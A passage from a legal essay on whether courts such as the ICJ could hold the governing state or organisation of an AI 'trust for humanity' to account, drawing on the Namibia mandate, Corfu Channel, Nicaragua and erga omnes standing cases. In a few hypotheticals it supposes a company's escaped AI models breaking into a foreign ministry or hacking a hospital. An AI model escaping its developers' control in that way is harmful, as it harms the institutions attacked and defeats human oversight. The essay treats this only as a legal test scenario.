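The rule leaves some claims open. In 1992 the Court agreed to hear Nauru's claim against Australia over land ruined by phosphate mining, although Australia had administered the island jointly with Britain and New Zealand under a UN trusteeship. The judges could assess Australia's conduct without first ruling on the other two, and Australia settled the case the following year. Suppose a US government AI project rented a data centre in Norway, which has an optional clause declaration. A claim that Norway was helping the United States break its duties to humanity would probably fail, but a claim that Norway had neglected to inspect the data centre might survive.

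### Suing the home state for what a company does

In test case A the claimant would have to sue the United States over OpenAI's conduct. It could argue that the conduct was legally the state's own, which lawyers call attribution. The UN's International Law Commission set out the rules in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. A state is responsible for:

- its own organs, such as ministries, courts and the army
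- private bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that runs a prison
- people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control
- private conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own.

A state does not become responsible for a company's conduct just by incorporating it, regulating it or buying its products, or normally even by owning it. Control is also hard to prove. In the 1986 Nicaragua judgment, the ICJ found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, but did not attribute their abuses to the United States. Nicaragua would have had to show that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the abuses took place. By that standard, a large government contract would not make OpenAI's decisions those of the United States. But if officials instructed the company to cut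 off foreign hospitals during a cyberattack, the United States would be responsible for that act.

Alternatively, the claimant could accept that the company had acted privately and sue the state for failing to restrain it. The ICJ took this approach in the 1949 Corfu Channel case. Nobody proved who had laid the mines, but the judges concluded that Albania must have known about them and had failed to warn the ships. They relied on every state's duty not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights.

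The climate opinion of July 2025 applies similar reasoning to private business. The ICJ advised that a state may be responsible if it fails to take the regulatory and legislative measures needed to limit emissions by private actors under its jurisdiction. The breach is the state's own lack of diligence, so the claimant need not attribute the emissions to the state. The opinion is advisory, but it carries weight. Ninety-one states and entities filed statements, the most in any advisory proceeding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ)* (2025).

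This is the best legal argument for holding a home state responsible for an AI company, but it depends on an analogy to the climate duties, which come from environmental treaties and a customary rule about significant environmental harm. A claimant would have to persuade the Court that a comparable duty covered harm from AI. The older duty is broader but depends on what the government knew. If OpenAI's escaped models had broken into a foreign ministry instead of another AI company, the claimant would have to prove that US officials knew of the danger. The suspicions of OpenAI's staff in June would probably not be enough.

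Neither argument creates jurisdiction. Without a US declaration, the claimant would still need a treaty clause that covered the complaint.

### What the Court could order

If the claimant won, the Court could declare that the home state had broken its obligations and order it to stop. It could also require the state to give assurances that it would not repeat the breach and to make reparation, such as compensation. The Court can order provisional measures quickly. Nicaragua obtained them a month after filing. The Court has held since 2001 that these orders are binding.

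An order to regulate a company would not remove it as trustee. The ICJ usually lets a state choose how to comply, and the United States could meet a duty of diligence by requiring inspections, limiting dangerous releases or fining the company. To win an order for removal, the claimant would have to show that no lesser measure could satisfy the duty. Even then, the judgment would bind only the states in the case, so OpenAI's foundation would keep its power to appoint the company's directors until someone with authority under American law took that power away.

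The Court can sometimes order a state to give up control. In 2002 it ruled that the Bakassi peninsula belonged to Cameroon and ordered Nigeria to withdraw its administration and forces. Nigeria withdrew its troops in 2006 and completed the handover in 2008. But Cameroon won because it had the better title to the land. Even with evidence that the trustee had behaved badly, a state suing over AI could ask for a similar order only if a treaty gave it, or some other body, the right to take over.

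### Making a state comply

Article 94 of the UN Charter requires each member to comply with the ICJ's decision in any case to which it is a party. If a state refuses, its opponent can turn to the Security Council, which may make recommendations or decide on measures to enforce the judgment.

In October 1986 Nicaragua asked the UN Security Council to act on the Court's judgment against the United States. The American delegate told the Council that the request had no merit because the United States had never consented to the case. But Article 36 of the Statute leaves disputes over jurisdiction to the Court, which had already ruled against the United States on that point. Five countries then submitted a draft resolution (UN Security Council, 1986) that recalled the duty to comply with the Court's decisions. United Nations records show that on 28 October eleven members voted for it, three abstained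 and the United States vetoed it. Six days later the General Assembly called for immediate compliance in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), but the Assembly could not enforce the judgment. Nicaragua dropped the case in 1991, after a change of government and before the Court had fixed any compensation.

In the United States, *Medellín v. Texas* (2008) largely rules out having national judges enforce an ICJ judgment instead. José Ernesto Medellín was a Mexican citizen on death row in Texas whom the police had not told, as a treaty required, that he could ask his consulate for help. Mexico sued the United States over his case and about fifty others, and in 2004 the ICJ ordered the United States to review the convictions and sentences by means of its own choosing. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but the Texas courts refused.

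The US Supreme Court ruled for Texas by six votes to three. The majority read Article 94 as a commitment to future action by the political branches, so American courts did not have to apply the ICJ's judgment as law. The remedy for noncompliance lay with the Security Council, where the United States had a veto, and the majority thought this suggested that ICJ judgments were not meant to be automatically enforceable in American courts. The president could not turn the judgment into domestic law alone, although Congress could have done so by statute. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008, even though the ICJ had ordered the United States that July to take all necessary measures to prevent it.

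American officials can still comply voluntarily if domestic law gives them the power. Oklahoma's governor commuted the death sentence of another Mexican prisoner in 2004, partly because of the ICJ's ruling. Similarly, an ICJ judgment involving an AI company might lead an attorney general to open a case or Congress to pass a law, but the removal itself would rest on American law.

### Applying the rules to the three test cases

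In test case A, nobody could sue OpenAI at the ICJ, and a state suing the United States would have to fit its complaint into an existing treaty. Iran's 2018 case shows how much this can narrow a complaint. Iran objected to the return of American nuclear sanctions, but the nuclear agreement had no clause allowing disputes to go to the court, so Iran relied on the 1955 treaty, which protected trade between the two countries. Iran wanted all the restored sanctions lifted, but the court's provisional measures protected only trade in certain humanitarian goods and the payments needed for it. A country that sued over OpenAI under a commercial treaty might obtain fairer access for its companies, but the judges would have no occasion to decide who should control the technology.

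Article 34 is no obstacle in test case B, because the trustee is a state. The claimant might be able to rely on a speech by the trustee's president. In the French nuclear tests cases, the ICJ held in 1974 that France had bound itself by publicly announcing an end to its atmospheric tests. A president who declared that the country's AI belonged to all humanity could bind the country under international law in the same way, if the words were specific and showed an intention to be bound.

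Consent remains the main difficulty. The ICJ could not hear the case against the United States, China, Russia or France without a suitable treaty or their agreement, and Britain could probably withdraw its consent during the notice period. A project run by Germany or Japan would be easier to challenge because both have declarations accepting the Court's jurisdiction, although the claimant would have to check their reservations. Before the Court could order a transfer, the claimant would also need a better right to the technology than the state holding it, as Cameroon had a better right than Nigeria to Bakassi.

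In test case C, the treaty organisation could not be a defendant. One member could sue another if the founding treaty had a compromissory clause, but Forethought's draft lacks one. With such a clause, a member might sue the United States over how it had used its 52% of the votes, for example to block an inspection that the treaty required.

The Monetary Gold rule need not prevent such a claim. In 2008 Greece objected to Macedonia's admission to NATO, despite having promised in a 1995 agreement not to block its membership of international organisations under a provisional name. Greece argued at the ICJ that NATO had made the decision and was not before the Court. In 2011 the Court held that it could assess Greece's conduct without ruling on NATO's, and that Greece had broken its promise. It only declared the breach, and Macedonia did not join NATO until 2020, after settling the dispute with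 Greece and changing its name. A member of the AI organisation might win a similar declaration about an American vote, but the organisation would still hold the models.

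## How South Africa lost its mandate over Namibia

The ICJ has once helped to end an international trusteeship, South Africa's League of Nations mandate over the territory now called Namibia. A mandate was a grant of power to run a former colony for its inhabitants' benefit. Two African states sued South Africa and lost in 1966. The United Nations then voted to end the mandate, and in 1971 the Court advised that the termination was valid. South Africa objected to the proceedings, but the Court did not need its consent to give an advisory opinion.

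### The mandate as a trust

Germany gave up its colonies after the First World War, and some of the victors wanted to annex them. Article 22 of the Covenant, the founding treaty of the League of Nations, ruled this out and provided for "advanced nations" to govern the colonies on the League's behalf. It called the well-being and development of peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves" "a sacred trust of civilisation". The wording is colonial, but it placed legal duties on the governing state.

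The League's Council settled the terms for South West Africa, as Namibia was then called, on 17 December 1920. South Africa could govern the territory as if it were part of South Africa and apply its own laws there. In exchange it had to:

- promote the inhabitants' well-being and social progress "to the utmost"
- send the Council an annual report
- obtain the Council's consent before changing the mandate's terms
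- answer before the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, if another League member had a dispute with it about the mandate.

From 1923 the inhabitants could also petition the League, but only by way of the government they were complaining about.

The League dissolved in April 1946. The UN had set up a new trusteeship system with closer supervision, and every other state that held a mandate either moved its territories into that system or offered them independence. South Africa asked to absorb Namibia instead. The General Assembly refused, and South Africa said it would go on governing in the spirit of the mandate. In July 1949 it told the UN it would stop sending reports "in the interests of efficient administration".

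The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for advice. South Africa argued that the mandate had lapsed along with the League. In *International Status of South-West Africa* (1950), the Court replied that South Africa's authority over the territory came from the mandate and would have lapsed with it, so South Africa could not keep the rights while denying the duties. By twelve votes to two, the Court advised that the duties continued and that the UN had taken over the League's supervision. The judges agreed unanimously that South Africa could not change the territory's status alone, but they found by eight votes to six that it did not have to place the territory under the new trusteeship system.

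The International Court of Justice also described the mandate as serving the interests of the inhabitants "and of humanity in general". South Africa was therefore a trustee for humanity in a loose sense, although its main duties were to the people of one territory. South Africa would not accept UN supervision, even if it was no stricter than the League's had been, and talks broke down in 1959.

### The lawsuit that failed

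Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, sued South Africa at the ICJ on 4 November 1960. They accused it of neglecting the inhabitants' well-being, setting up military bases in the territory and trying to change the mandate without the UN's consent. They relied on Article 7 of the mandate, a compromissory clause that sent "any dispute whatever" with another League member to the Permanent Court. The ICJ's Statute transferred such clauses to the ICJ. South Africa objected that the League no longer had any members.

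The International Court of Justice rejected this objection by eight votes to seven in the *South-West Africa Cases (Ethiopia v. South Africa; Liberia v. South Africa)* (1962). The judges reasoned that the League's Council had needed unanimity, so it could not overrule a state that ignored its criticism, and that neither the Council nor the League could appear in court. A lawsuit by a member state was therefore the "final bulwark" against abuse of the trust, and the judges refused to remove that protection because of a literal reading of one phrase.

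Four years later the Court dismissed the case without ruling on any of the accusations. The judges split seven to seven, and the President, Sir Percy Spender, broke the tie with his casting vote. Spender had dissented in 1962, as had Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who now voted with him.

In *South-West Africa Cases (Second Phase)* (1966), the International Court of Justice distinguished two kinds of provision in the mandate. Some gave League members rights for themselves or their nationals, and a member could sue to protect those rights. The provisions on how South Africa treated the inhabitants created duties to the League as a body, and only the League's own organs could insist on them. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued over the second kind, so they had no legal right of their own to assert, even though the Court had jurisdiction over the trustee.

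The claimants argued that somebody had to be able to enforce a sacred trust. The Court answered that the trust was a moral ideal, with no legal effect beyond the rules the League had adopted to carry it out. If those rules left nobody able to sue, the Court had to accept the result. It also refused to recognise an *actio popularis*, a right of any member of a community to sue in the public interest. International law has since become more open to claims on behalf of the whole community.

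The judges drew opposite conclusions in 1962 and 1966 from the Council's inability to overrule South Africa. In 1962 they thought it made lawsuits essential. In 1966 they thought it unlikely that the League's founders had given each mandate holder a veto in the Council and also let any member sue over how it used that veto. The later reading may well be more accurate historically, but it meant that after almost six years of litigation, no judge had ruled on how South Africa treated the people it governed. The founders of an AI trust could avoid this outcome by stating in the compromissory clause which duties each member may enforce, including duties to people outside its own borders.

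### The United Nations ends the mandate

On 27 October 1966, a little over three months after the judgment, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 2145, *Question of South West Africa* (1966), by 114 votes to two. South Africa and Portugal voted against it, and Britain, France and Malawi abstained.

In the resolution, the UN General Assembly declared that South Africa had failed in its duties and had "in fact, disavowed the Mandate". It decided that the mandate was therefore over, that South Africa had no other right to govern the territory and that the UN would take direct responsibility for it. South African History Online's *UN ends SA mandate over South West Africa* reports that South Africa rejected the resolution as unconstitutional and contrary to international law. In 1967 the Assembly created a council to administer the territory, but South Africa would not let its members in.

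The Assembly could not make South Africa leave, so it turned to the Security Council. In 1969 the Council told South Africa to withdraw by 4 October. On 30 January 1970, in resolution 276, the Council declared South Africa's continued presence illegal and called on all states to avoid dealings with South Africa that implied it was legal. That July the Council asked the ICJ what legal consequences South Africa's continued presence had for states.

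### Why the Court accepted the removal

France and South Africa argued that the General Assembly had exceeded its powers by ending the mandate in 1966. The International Court of Justice said in *Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence of South Africa* (1971) that it had no power of judicial review over the UN's political bodies, and that the Security Council had not asked it whether the resolutions were valid. But it examined the objections to the resolutions because it could not describe their consequences without doing so. This was close to judicial review in practice, although a finding against the Assembly would not have annulled its resolution.

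In its main argument, the Court applied the law of treaties because the mandate rested on an international agreement. A party that disowns or fails to perform its obligations cannot keep the rights it claims under the same relationship. The other side may end a treaty for a material breach, which means either repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose, and the Assembly had found that South Africa had done both.

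Neither the Covenant nor the mandate mentioned any power to end a mandate for misconduct. The judges held that every treaty includes a power to end it for misconduct unless the parties have excluded it, though the power does not extend to provisions in humanitarian treaties that protect people. South Africa argued that the drafters had meant mandates to be permanent, since the final Covenant left out a provision in President Woodrow Wilson's draft that would have let the inhabitants ask the League for a different governing state. The Court thought Wilson had assumed that a mandate could be revoked. It also quoted a 1918 proposal by Jan Smuts, a South African general who later became prime minister, to let the League transfer a mandate to another state after "flagrant and prolonged abuse". Smuts had other territories in mind, but the judges thought the principle was the same.

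South Africa next objected that the League had acted by unanimity, so nobody could revoke the mandate without South Africa's vote. The Court answered that the law could not require a wrongdoer's consent to a termination caused by its own wrong. An AI trustee's home state might well hold a blocking vote, as the United States would in Forethought's plan. The Court's answer would help a claimant only if some other body had the power to act.

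The judges also held that a political body could make such a finding. They relied on the 1966 judgment, which had left disputes over the conduct of a mandate to the League's political organs. If those organs could not act because they were not courts, and member states could not sue, there would be no remedy for even the gravest breach. Because the Court regarded the UN as the supervisor of the mandate, it did not accept that the Assembly had been judge in its own cause.

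South Africa also wanted to present evidence that apartheid, its system of racial separation, benefited the inhabitants. It proposed to hold a plebiscite in Namibia and supervise it jointly with the Court. The judges refused both requests. They held that the laws themselves denied fundamental human rights and so violated the UN Charter, whatever the government's motives.

But the termination did not depend on that finding. *Separate opinion of Judge Dillard* explains that the Court had not upheld the revocation by analysing apartheid's motives or effects, which no court had ever examined. The judges could rely instead on South Africa's openly announced refusal to report or accept supervision. This supports the view that a trustee's refusal to be audited gives judges firmer ground for removing it than a dispute over whether it has done more harm than good.

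The International Court of Justice advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa had to leave Namibia immediately. It also advised, by eleven votes to four, that UN members had to treat South Africa's presence as illegal and give it no support. For example, they could not make treaties with South Africa when it claimed to act for Namibia, or enter business dealings with it that might entrench its rule there. The judges made an exception for acts such as registering births and marriages, because ignoring those would hurt the inhabitants.

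### The two dissents

Fitzmaurice and the French judge André Gros had been in the majority in 1966 and were the only judges to vote against both parts of the 1971 opinion. Neither thought South Africa could do as it liked with the territory. Fitzmaurice (1971), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice*, considered the mandate and all its duties still in force and denied that South Africa could annex Namibia. Gros thought South Africa ought to negotiate a move to the UN trusteeship system.

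Fitzmaurice mainly objected that nobody had given the UN the League's role. He argued that the League's powers did not pass automatically to a new organisation, and that South Africa had never agreed to the change. He thought even the League could not have revoked a mandate unless the state that held it agreed. In his view, the General Assembly could only discuss and recommend, with a few exceptions that did not apply. The Security Council could act to keep the peace, but it could not permanently change who had the right to govern a territory.

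Fitzmaurice also attacked the finding of breach. He argued that the duty to report to the UN rested on the 1950 opinion, which was only advisory and which lawyers had criticised ever since. In his view, South Africa could not fundamentally breach an obligation that no binding decision had established. He questioned whether it was "becoming to a court of law" to treat the harm of apartheid as self-evident and refuse to hear the other side.

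In his dissenting opinion, Judge Gros (1971) agreed that resolution 2145 was only a recommendation, and doubted that the vote showed real agreement on the law. He counted twenty-four states that had expressed opposition, reservations or doubt, nineteen of which still voted in favour. He argued that even if the mandate was a treaty, one party could not end it merely by alleging a breach. A third party, such as an arbitrator or a court, first had to decide between the two sides.

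The dissenters had a fair procedural point about apartheid, but their case on it was weak overall because the laws explicitly classified people by race. Their objection about the reporting duty is harder to answer. The Court treated an advisory opinion as having settled that the duty existed, then relied on that duty to justify ending the mandate. The best reply is that South Africa had itself accepted UN involvement. In 1946 it submitted the territory's future to the Assembly's "judgment", and in 1947 it undertook to continue its reports. A government that had never made such concessions would have a better defence.

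The objections also show that the Assembly's revocation of the mandate depended heavily on the UN's claim to be the League's successor. Without that claim, the Assembly would have been a group of states declaring that another state had lost its rights. The founders of an AI trust could prevent most of this argument by naming the supervisor, stating who takes over if that body dissolves, and expressly empowering the supervisor to remove the trustee.

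### From the opinion to independence

South Africa rejected the opinion and stayed in Namibia. The Court had recognised that declaring a situation illegal does not end it, and had left any further measures to the Security Council. In 1975, 1976 and 1981, Britain, France and the United States vetoed proposed sanctions over Namibia. Meanwhile, the South West Africa People's Organisation fought a guerrilla war for independence, and South African forces fought Cuban and Angolan troops across the border in Angola.

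In December 1988, South Africa, Angola and Cuba agreed on a settlement that linked Namibian independence to the departure of Cuban troops from Angola. The UN supervised elections in November 1989, and Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, more than twenty-three years after the General Assembly ended the mandate and almost nineteen years after the advisory opinion. The opinion helped to deny South Africa any recognised claim to the territory, but military and diplomatic pressure probably did more to make it leave.

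The General Assembly had removed the trustee, the Security Council had ordered it out, and the Court had explained why the removal was lawful and how other states should respond. None of them could carry out the handover while South Africa's army held the territory.

### How the Court can advise without consent

Article 96 of the UN Charter lets the General Assembly or the Security Council ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on "any legal question". Other UN organs and specialised agencies may ask if the Assembly has authorised them, but only about matters within their own work. In 1996 the Court turned down a question from the World Health Organization about the legality of nuclear weapons because it fell outside the agency's work, but answered the Assembly's question on the subject the same day. Individuals, companies and single states cannot ask for an opinion.

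The Court can give an advisory opinion without the consent of the state concerned, because the opinion goes to the body that asked for it and does not bind the state. The Court can still decline to answer, and states that want to avoid an opinion usually cite the *Eastern Carelia* case of 1923. Finland had accused Soviet Russia of breaking a promise of autonomy for that region. The League's Council asked the Permanent Court for advice, but Russia did not belong to the League and refused to take part. The Permanent Court declined because answering would have meant deciding the dispute without Russia's consent.

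South Africa relied on this precedent in 1971. The International Court of Justice replied that South Africa was a UN member, and so had accepted Article 96, and that it had appeared and argued its case. The Court also said that the Security Council was seeking advice about its own decisions, not a ruling on a dispute between states. It added that it should refuse a request only for "compelling reasons".

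Gros thought this ignored what was happening in the courtroom, where South Africa was answering accusations like any defendant. But it did not have a defendant's protections. In a contentious case, a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench may appoint one for the case. The Court refused South Africa's request to appoint one, saying that no dispute between states was pending. It also kept on the bench a judge who, as a diplomat, had helped draft an earlier Security Council resolution on Namibia. These decisions gave South Africa reason to question the Court's impartiality, even if a different bench would have reached the same result.

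The same objection came up in the *Western Sahara* case of 1975. Morocco had proposed taking its dispute with Spain over the territory to the ICJ, but Spain had not agreed. The General Assembly then asked the Court about the territory's legal status before Spain colonised it. Spain protested that this got around its refusal. The judges accepted that a state's lack of consent could be a reason to decline if answering would bypass its right to keep its disputes out of court. They answered anyway, because the Assembly needed the advice for its own work on decolonisation.

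The objection was stronger in the *Chagos* case of 2019. Britain had separated the Chagos Islands from its colony of Mauritius in 1965, three years before Mauritius became independent. Mauritius wanted the islands back, but the Commonwealth exclusion in Britain's declaration prevented it from suing. The General Assembly asked the ICJ whether Britain had lawfully completed the decolonisation of Mauritius. The Court advised, by thirteen votes to one, that Britain had not and that it had to end its administration of the islands as rapidly as possible. The American judge, Joan Donoghue, dissented because she thought the Court had circumvented Britain's lack of consent.

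Britain at first kept control of the Chagos Islands and stressed that the ICJ's opinion was not binding. In May 2025 it signed a treaty to transfer sovereignty to Mauritius while keeping the military base on the largest island, Diego Garcia. The opinion also influenced a 2021 ruling by a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, in a case Mauritius had brought against the Maldives over their maritime boundary. The Maldives argued that the judges could not proceed without Britain, which also claimed the islands. The chamber disagreed and treated the opinion as having effectively settled the question of sovereignty.

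This suggests a way around the *Monetary Gold* rule for a claimant that cannot sue an AI trustee's home state. If the General Assembly first obtained an opinion that the home state had broken its duties, a court might then hear a claim against an ally for helping it. The ICJ has not accepted this route, and the result may be limited to decolonisation, where the UN has long had a role.

### Asking the Court about an AI trustee

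The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion on an AI trustee. No state has a veto there, and a simple majority has been enough in practice. The Assembly requested the nuclear weapons opinion in 1994 by seventy-eight votes to forty-three, with the United States, Russia, Britain and France opposed. It adopted a resolution on safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems in March 2024, and another setting up an international scientific panel on AI in August 2025. Neither resolution asked for an advisory opinion, and the panel assesses evidence but has no supervisory role.

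In test case B, a government has promised to run an AI project for all humanity but refuses to admit inspectors. The Assembly might ask what legal consequences follow for states. The judges could decide whether the promise was binding, whether the refusal broke it and how other states should respond. It would be much harder for them to find that the government had lost its right to hold the technology.

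South Africa had no right to govern Namibia apart from the mandate. It claimed one based on military conquest and long occupation, but the mandates system had ruled out annexation and the Court rejected the claim. The US government would own its computers and models under American law, whatever it had promised the rest of the world. If the Assembly declared the trust over, the government would keep the models but no longer have a duty to humanity.

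The Assembly also has no inherited power to supervise AI. The 1971 majority accepted that the Assembly usually only recommends, but allowed it to do more as the mandate's established supervisor. A resolution removing the United States as trustee would have no such basis. In South Africa's case, the Security Council's binding decisions helped make up for the Assembly's limited powers, but the United States could veto any such decision against itself.

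The last difficulty is that a president's speech is a promise by one government, not a treaty. The other parties to a treaty can end it for material breach, but a promise by one government has no other parties. Other states could insist that the government keep its promise, but they would have no agreement to terminate.

An advisory opinion would have even less effect in test case A. The Court could advise other states on how to deal with OpenAI, but the foundation would keep its control under American law.

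Test case C is the closest to the mandate, because its founders could write the missing parts into a treaty. The AI organisation would hold its models on behalf of its members or the UN, report each year to a named supervisor and lose its right to the models if that supervisor found a material breach. The treaty could also make the ICJ's advice binding, as the UN's 1946 convention on its privileges and immunities does for disputes between the UN and its members. This would let the Court settle a dispute with the AI organisation even though the organisation could never be a party to a contentious case. The UN would have to cooperate, because only a body authorised under the Charter can request an advisory opinion. The International Atomic Energy Agency, a common model for AI proposals, has had that authorisation since 1957.

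If the organisation refused to give up its models, the members would depend on other states to isolate it, as the UN depended on them to isolate South Africa. Governments could stop supplying chips and electricity but keep using the organisation's medical systems, much as the Court let them recognise births and marriages in Namibia. Isolation would work best if the data centres were in a country willing to enforce it. If they were all in the United States and the US government backed the organisation, the other members could be in the UN's position after 1971, with a favourable opinion but no access to what the trustee held.

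## Who could sue when everyone is a beneficiary

In 1966 Ethiopia and Liberia lost their case over Namibia because the judges held that neither had a legal right of its own to enforce. A lawsuit over a trust for all humanity could fail in the same way. In private trust law, any beneficiary can sue the trustee, such as a grandchild whose interests were neglected. Public law is often stricter. Many courts turn away claimants whose injury everyone else shares, because they think such complaints belong in politics. Under those rules, nobody might be able to challenge a breach that harmed all of humanity equally.

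### States that sue for everyone

International law has become more open since 1966. The change began with a dispute over Barcelona Traction, a Canadian electricity company that operated in Spain, where a court declared it bankrupt in 1948. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders, but in *Barcelona Traction, Light and Power Company, Limited* (1970), the International Court of Justice ruled against Belgium because the right to complain belonged to Canada.

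But the Court added that a state owes some duties to the international community as a whole, such as obeying the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and racial discrimination. It called these duties *erga omnes*, Latin for "towards all", and said that all states have "a legal interest in their protection". According to the scholar Ardit Memeti, this was the concept's first appearance in international law. The concept did not help Belgium, and the Court left open whether a state with only this general interest could sue.

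The International Court of Justice (2012) answered this question for one treaty in *Belgium v. Senegal*. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad accused of mass torture, was living in Senegal, which the Convention against Torture required to prosecute or extradite him. Senegal objected that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes. The Court replied that all parties to the Convention share an interest in preventing torture, so each owes its duties to all the others (obligations *erga omnes partes*), and any party can sue over a breach. It reasoned that if it required a special interest, in many cases no state could sue. Belgium won, and in 2016 a special court in Senegal sentenced Habré to life in prison.

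The Gambia had even less connection with the people it sued for. In November 2019 it accused Myanmar, a country on another continent, of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. Its vice-president had told the UN that it would act on behalf of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, which could not sue because it is not a state. Myanmar argued that only an injured state could sue, and that Bangladesh, which had taken in hundreds of thousands of refugees, was the natural claimant.

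The International Court of Justice (2022) rejected, by fifteen votes to one, the argument that a state needs a special interest to sue under the Genocide Convention. Any party to the Convention could sue, whatever the victims' nationality. The judges observed that victims of genocide are often nationals of the state that commits it. If only the victims' own state could sue, they would often have no one to sue for them.

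On 19 November 2026 the Court found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had committed genocide. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, Myanmar must let displaced Rohingya return safely, give back or replace their property, and pay compensation where that is not enough. Within two years, it must report to the Court on its progress and on the compensation it proposes.

The lawyers Jane Alice Hofbauer and Philipp Janig point out in *Reparation for the Rohingya* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that before The Gambia's case against Myanmar, the Court had never ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not itself injured. A state suing over an AI trust could therefore seek more than a declaration. But the judges refused The Gambia's most ambitious request, which was to order Myanmar to grant citizenship to all Rohingya, as "beyond the scope" of what was appropriate. Removing an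 AI trustee would also change a country's internal arrangements, and the Court might be just as reluctant to order it.

If an AI treaty required the trustee to act for all people, the judges would probably treat that duty as *erga omnes partes* (owed to every member of the treaty), and any member could sue another for breaking it. It is less certain that any state could sue over a promise made in a president's speech. In the French nuclear tests cases, the Court noted that France had made its promises "publicly and *erga omnes*" (to all states). But the claimants, Australia and New Zealand, had their own complaints about the tests, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state without one could have enforced the promises.

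### Why a right to sue does not create jurisdiction

A claimant with standing still needs a court with power over the defendant, and at the ICJ that depends on consent. In *Belgium v. Senegal*, the judges dealt with jurisdiction before they considered standing. Under the Convention against Torture, a state can take a dispute to the Court only if negotiation has failed and the parties have been unable to organise an arbitration within six months of a request for one. Belgium met these conditions. It had also accused Senegal of breaking customary law by not prosecuting Habré for crimes against humanity, but the Court refused to consider this claim because Belgium had not raised it with Senegal before suing.

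Portugal's case over East Timor failed because of the same separation, even though the International Court of Justice called Portugal's argument that self-determination is an *erga omnes* right "irreproachable".

Sometimes a distant state is better placed to sue than the one that suffers most. If Bangladesh had sued Myanmar, Myanmar could have invoked Bangladesh's reservation to the Genocide Convention's clause on the ICJ against it, but The Gambia had no such reservation. The judges held that Myanmar's own reservation was irrelevant, since it applied to a different article, on appeals to other UN bodies. In test case C, a small member of the AI organisation with no reservations could likewise sue on everyone's behalf, as long as the treaty had a compromissory clause and the defendant had accepted it. In test case B, the United States could concede that its duty was *erga omnes* and still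 refuse to appear.

### Individuals in American and European courts

US federal courts apply an injury test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992). An environmental group objected that American agencies could fund projects abroad without consulting wildlife officials about endangered species. Two of its members had travelled to see the habitats of Nile crocodiles in Egypt and of elephants and leopards in Sri Lanka, and they said they hoped to return some day. The Court wanted more. A claimant must show:

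- an injury that is concrete, personal to the claimant, and either actual or imminent
- that the defendant's conduct caused it
- that a ruling in the claimant's favour would probably put it right.

The two members had no definite travel plans, so they had no imminent injury. Congress had passed a law allowing "any person" to sue over breaches of the Endangered Species Act, but the Court held that Congress could not turn the public's general interest in lawful government into a personal right to sue. So even a statute entitling every human being to sue over an AI trust would not open the federal courts to all of them.

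*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit agency that had wrongly marked thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. The Supreme Court held that 1,853 of them could claim damages because the agency had sent their false alerts to businesses, but the other 6,332 could not because their alerts had stayed in the agency's files. The Court also required claimants to establish standing separately for each remedy they want. A hospital hacked by an escaped AI model could probably claim damages, but to have the trustee removed, it would need to show that it was likely to be harmed again and that a new trustee would reduce the danger.

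In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors opposed to abortion challenged looser rules on an abortion drug that they neither prescribed nor used. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing. The doctors argued that if they could not sue, perhaps nobody could. The Court answered that this was no reason to grant them standing, since citizens can take such complaints to Congress, the president and the voters. That answer is much weaker for the foreign beneficiaries of an American AI trustee, who have no vote in the United States.

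An injury can meet the test even if many people share it. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue for information about a lobbying group's finances because a statute entitled the public to it. A law that required an AI trustee to publish its safety audits might give readers of those audits a similar claim. The injury test applies only in federal courts, and states can set looser rules for their own courts.

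The European Union has been stricter still with private people who challenge its acts directly. In *Plaumann v Commission* (1963), an importer of clementines challenged the European Commission's refusal to let Germany lower a customs duty on them. The Court of Justice required "individual concern", meaning the decision had to affect him because of something that set him apart from everybody else. He failed this test because anyone could start importing clementines.

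Under this test, the more people a harm affects, the less likely any of them is to get a hearing. In 2021 the same court dismissed a challenge to EU climate targets by families from several European countries, Kenya and Fiji. The families argued that climate change affected each of them differently, but the judges held that this did not distinguish them in the way the test requires. People neglected by an EU-run AI project would face the same difficulty, though they could ask a national court to refer a question about the EU's acts to the Court of Justice.

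The European Court of Human Rights partly got around this problem in *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz v. Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four of its members complained that weak climate policies exposed them to dangerous heat. The European Convention on Human Rights allows only victims to sue, and the judges feared that almost everybody could qualify as a victim in climate cases. They therefore required individuals to show both intense exposure and a pressing need for protection, which none of the four women did.

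The judges allowed the association to bring the case without requiring it to prove that any of its members would have qualified alone, because it was lawfully established, existed to defend people against this kind of threat, and could genuinely represent them. The association won. This approach avoids a flood of individual claims but still leaves the government open to challenge, and it would suit an AI trust well.

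It would help foreigners less. On the same day, the court rejected a climate case that six young people from Portugal had brought against their own country and thirty-two others. The court held that although the other countries' emissions might harm people in Portugal, this did not place those people under the other countries' jurisdiction for the purposes of the Convention. An association could probably use the Convention to challenge a French AI project on behalf of people in France, but not people in Kenya.

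### How charity law chooses a claimant

Charities already face this problem because the public cannot sue as a body. When an attorney general enforces a charity's duties, the charity has one main opponent, who can consider the whole case and has no personal stake in the money. But attorneys general have small charity departments and many other duties, and they answer to one state's government or voters. In an AI case, an attorney general might have to choose between the interests of all humanity and those of an important local employer.

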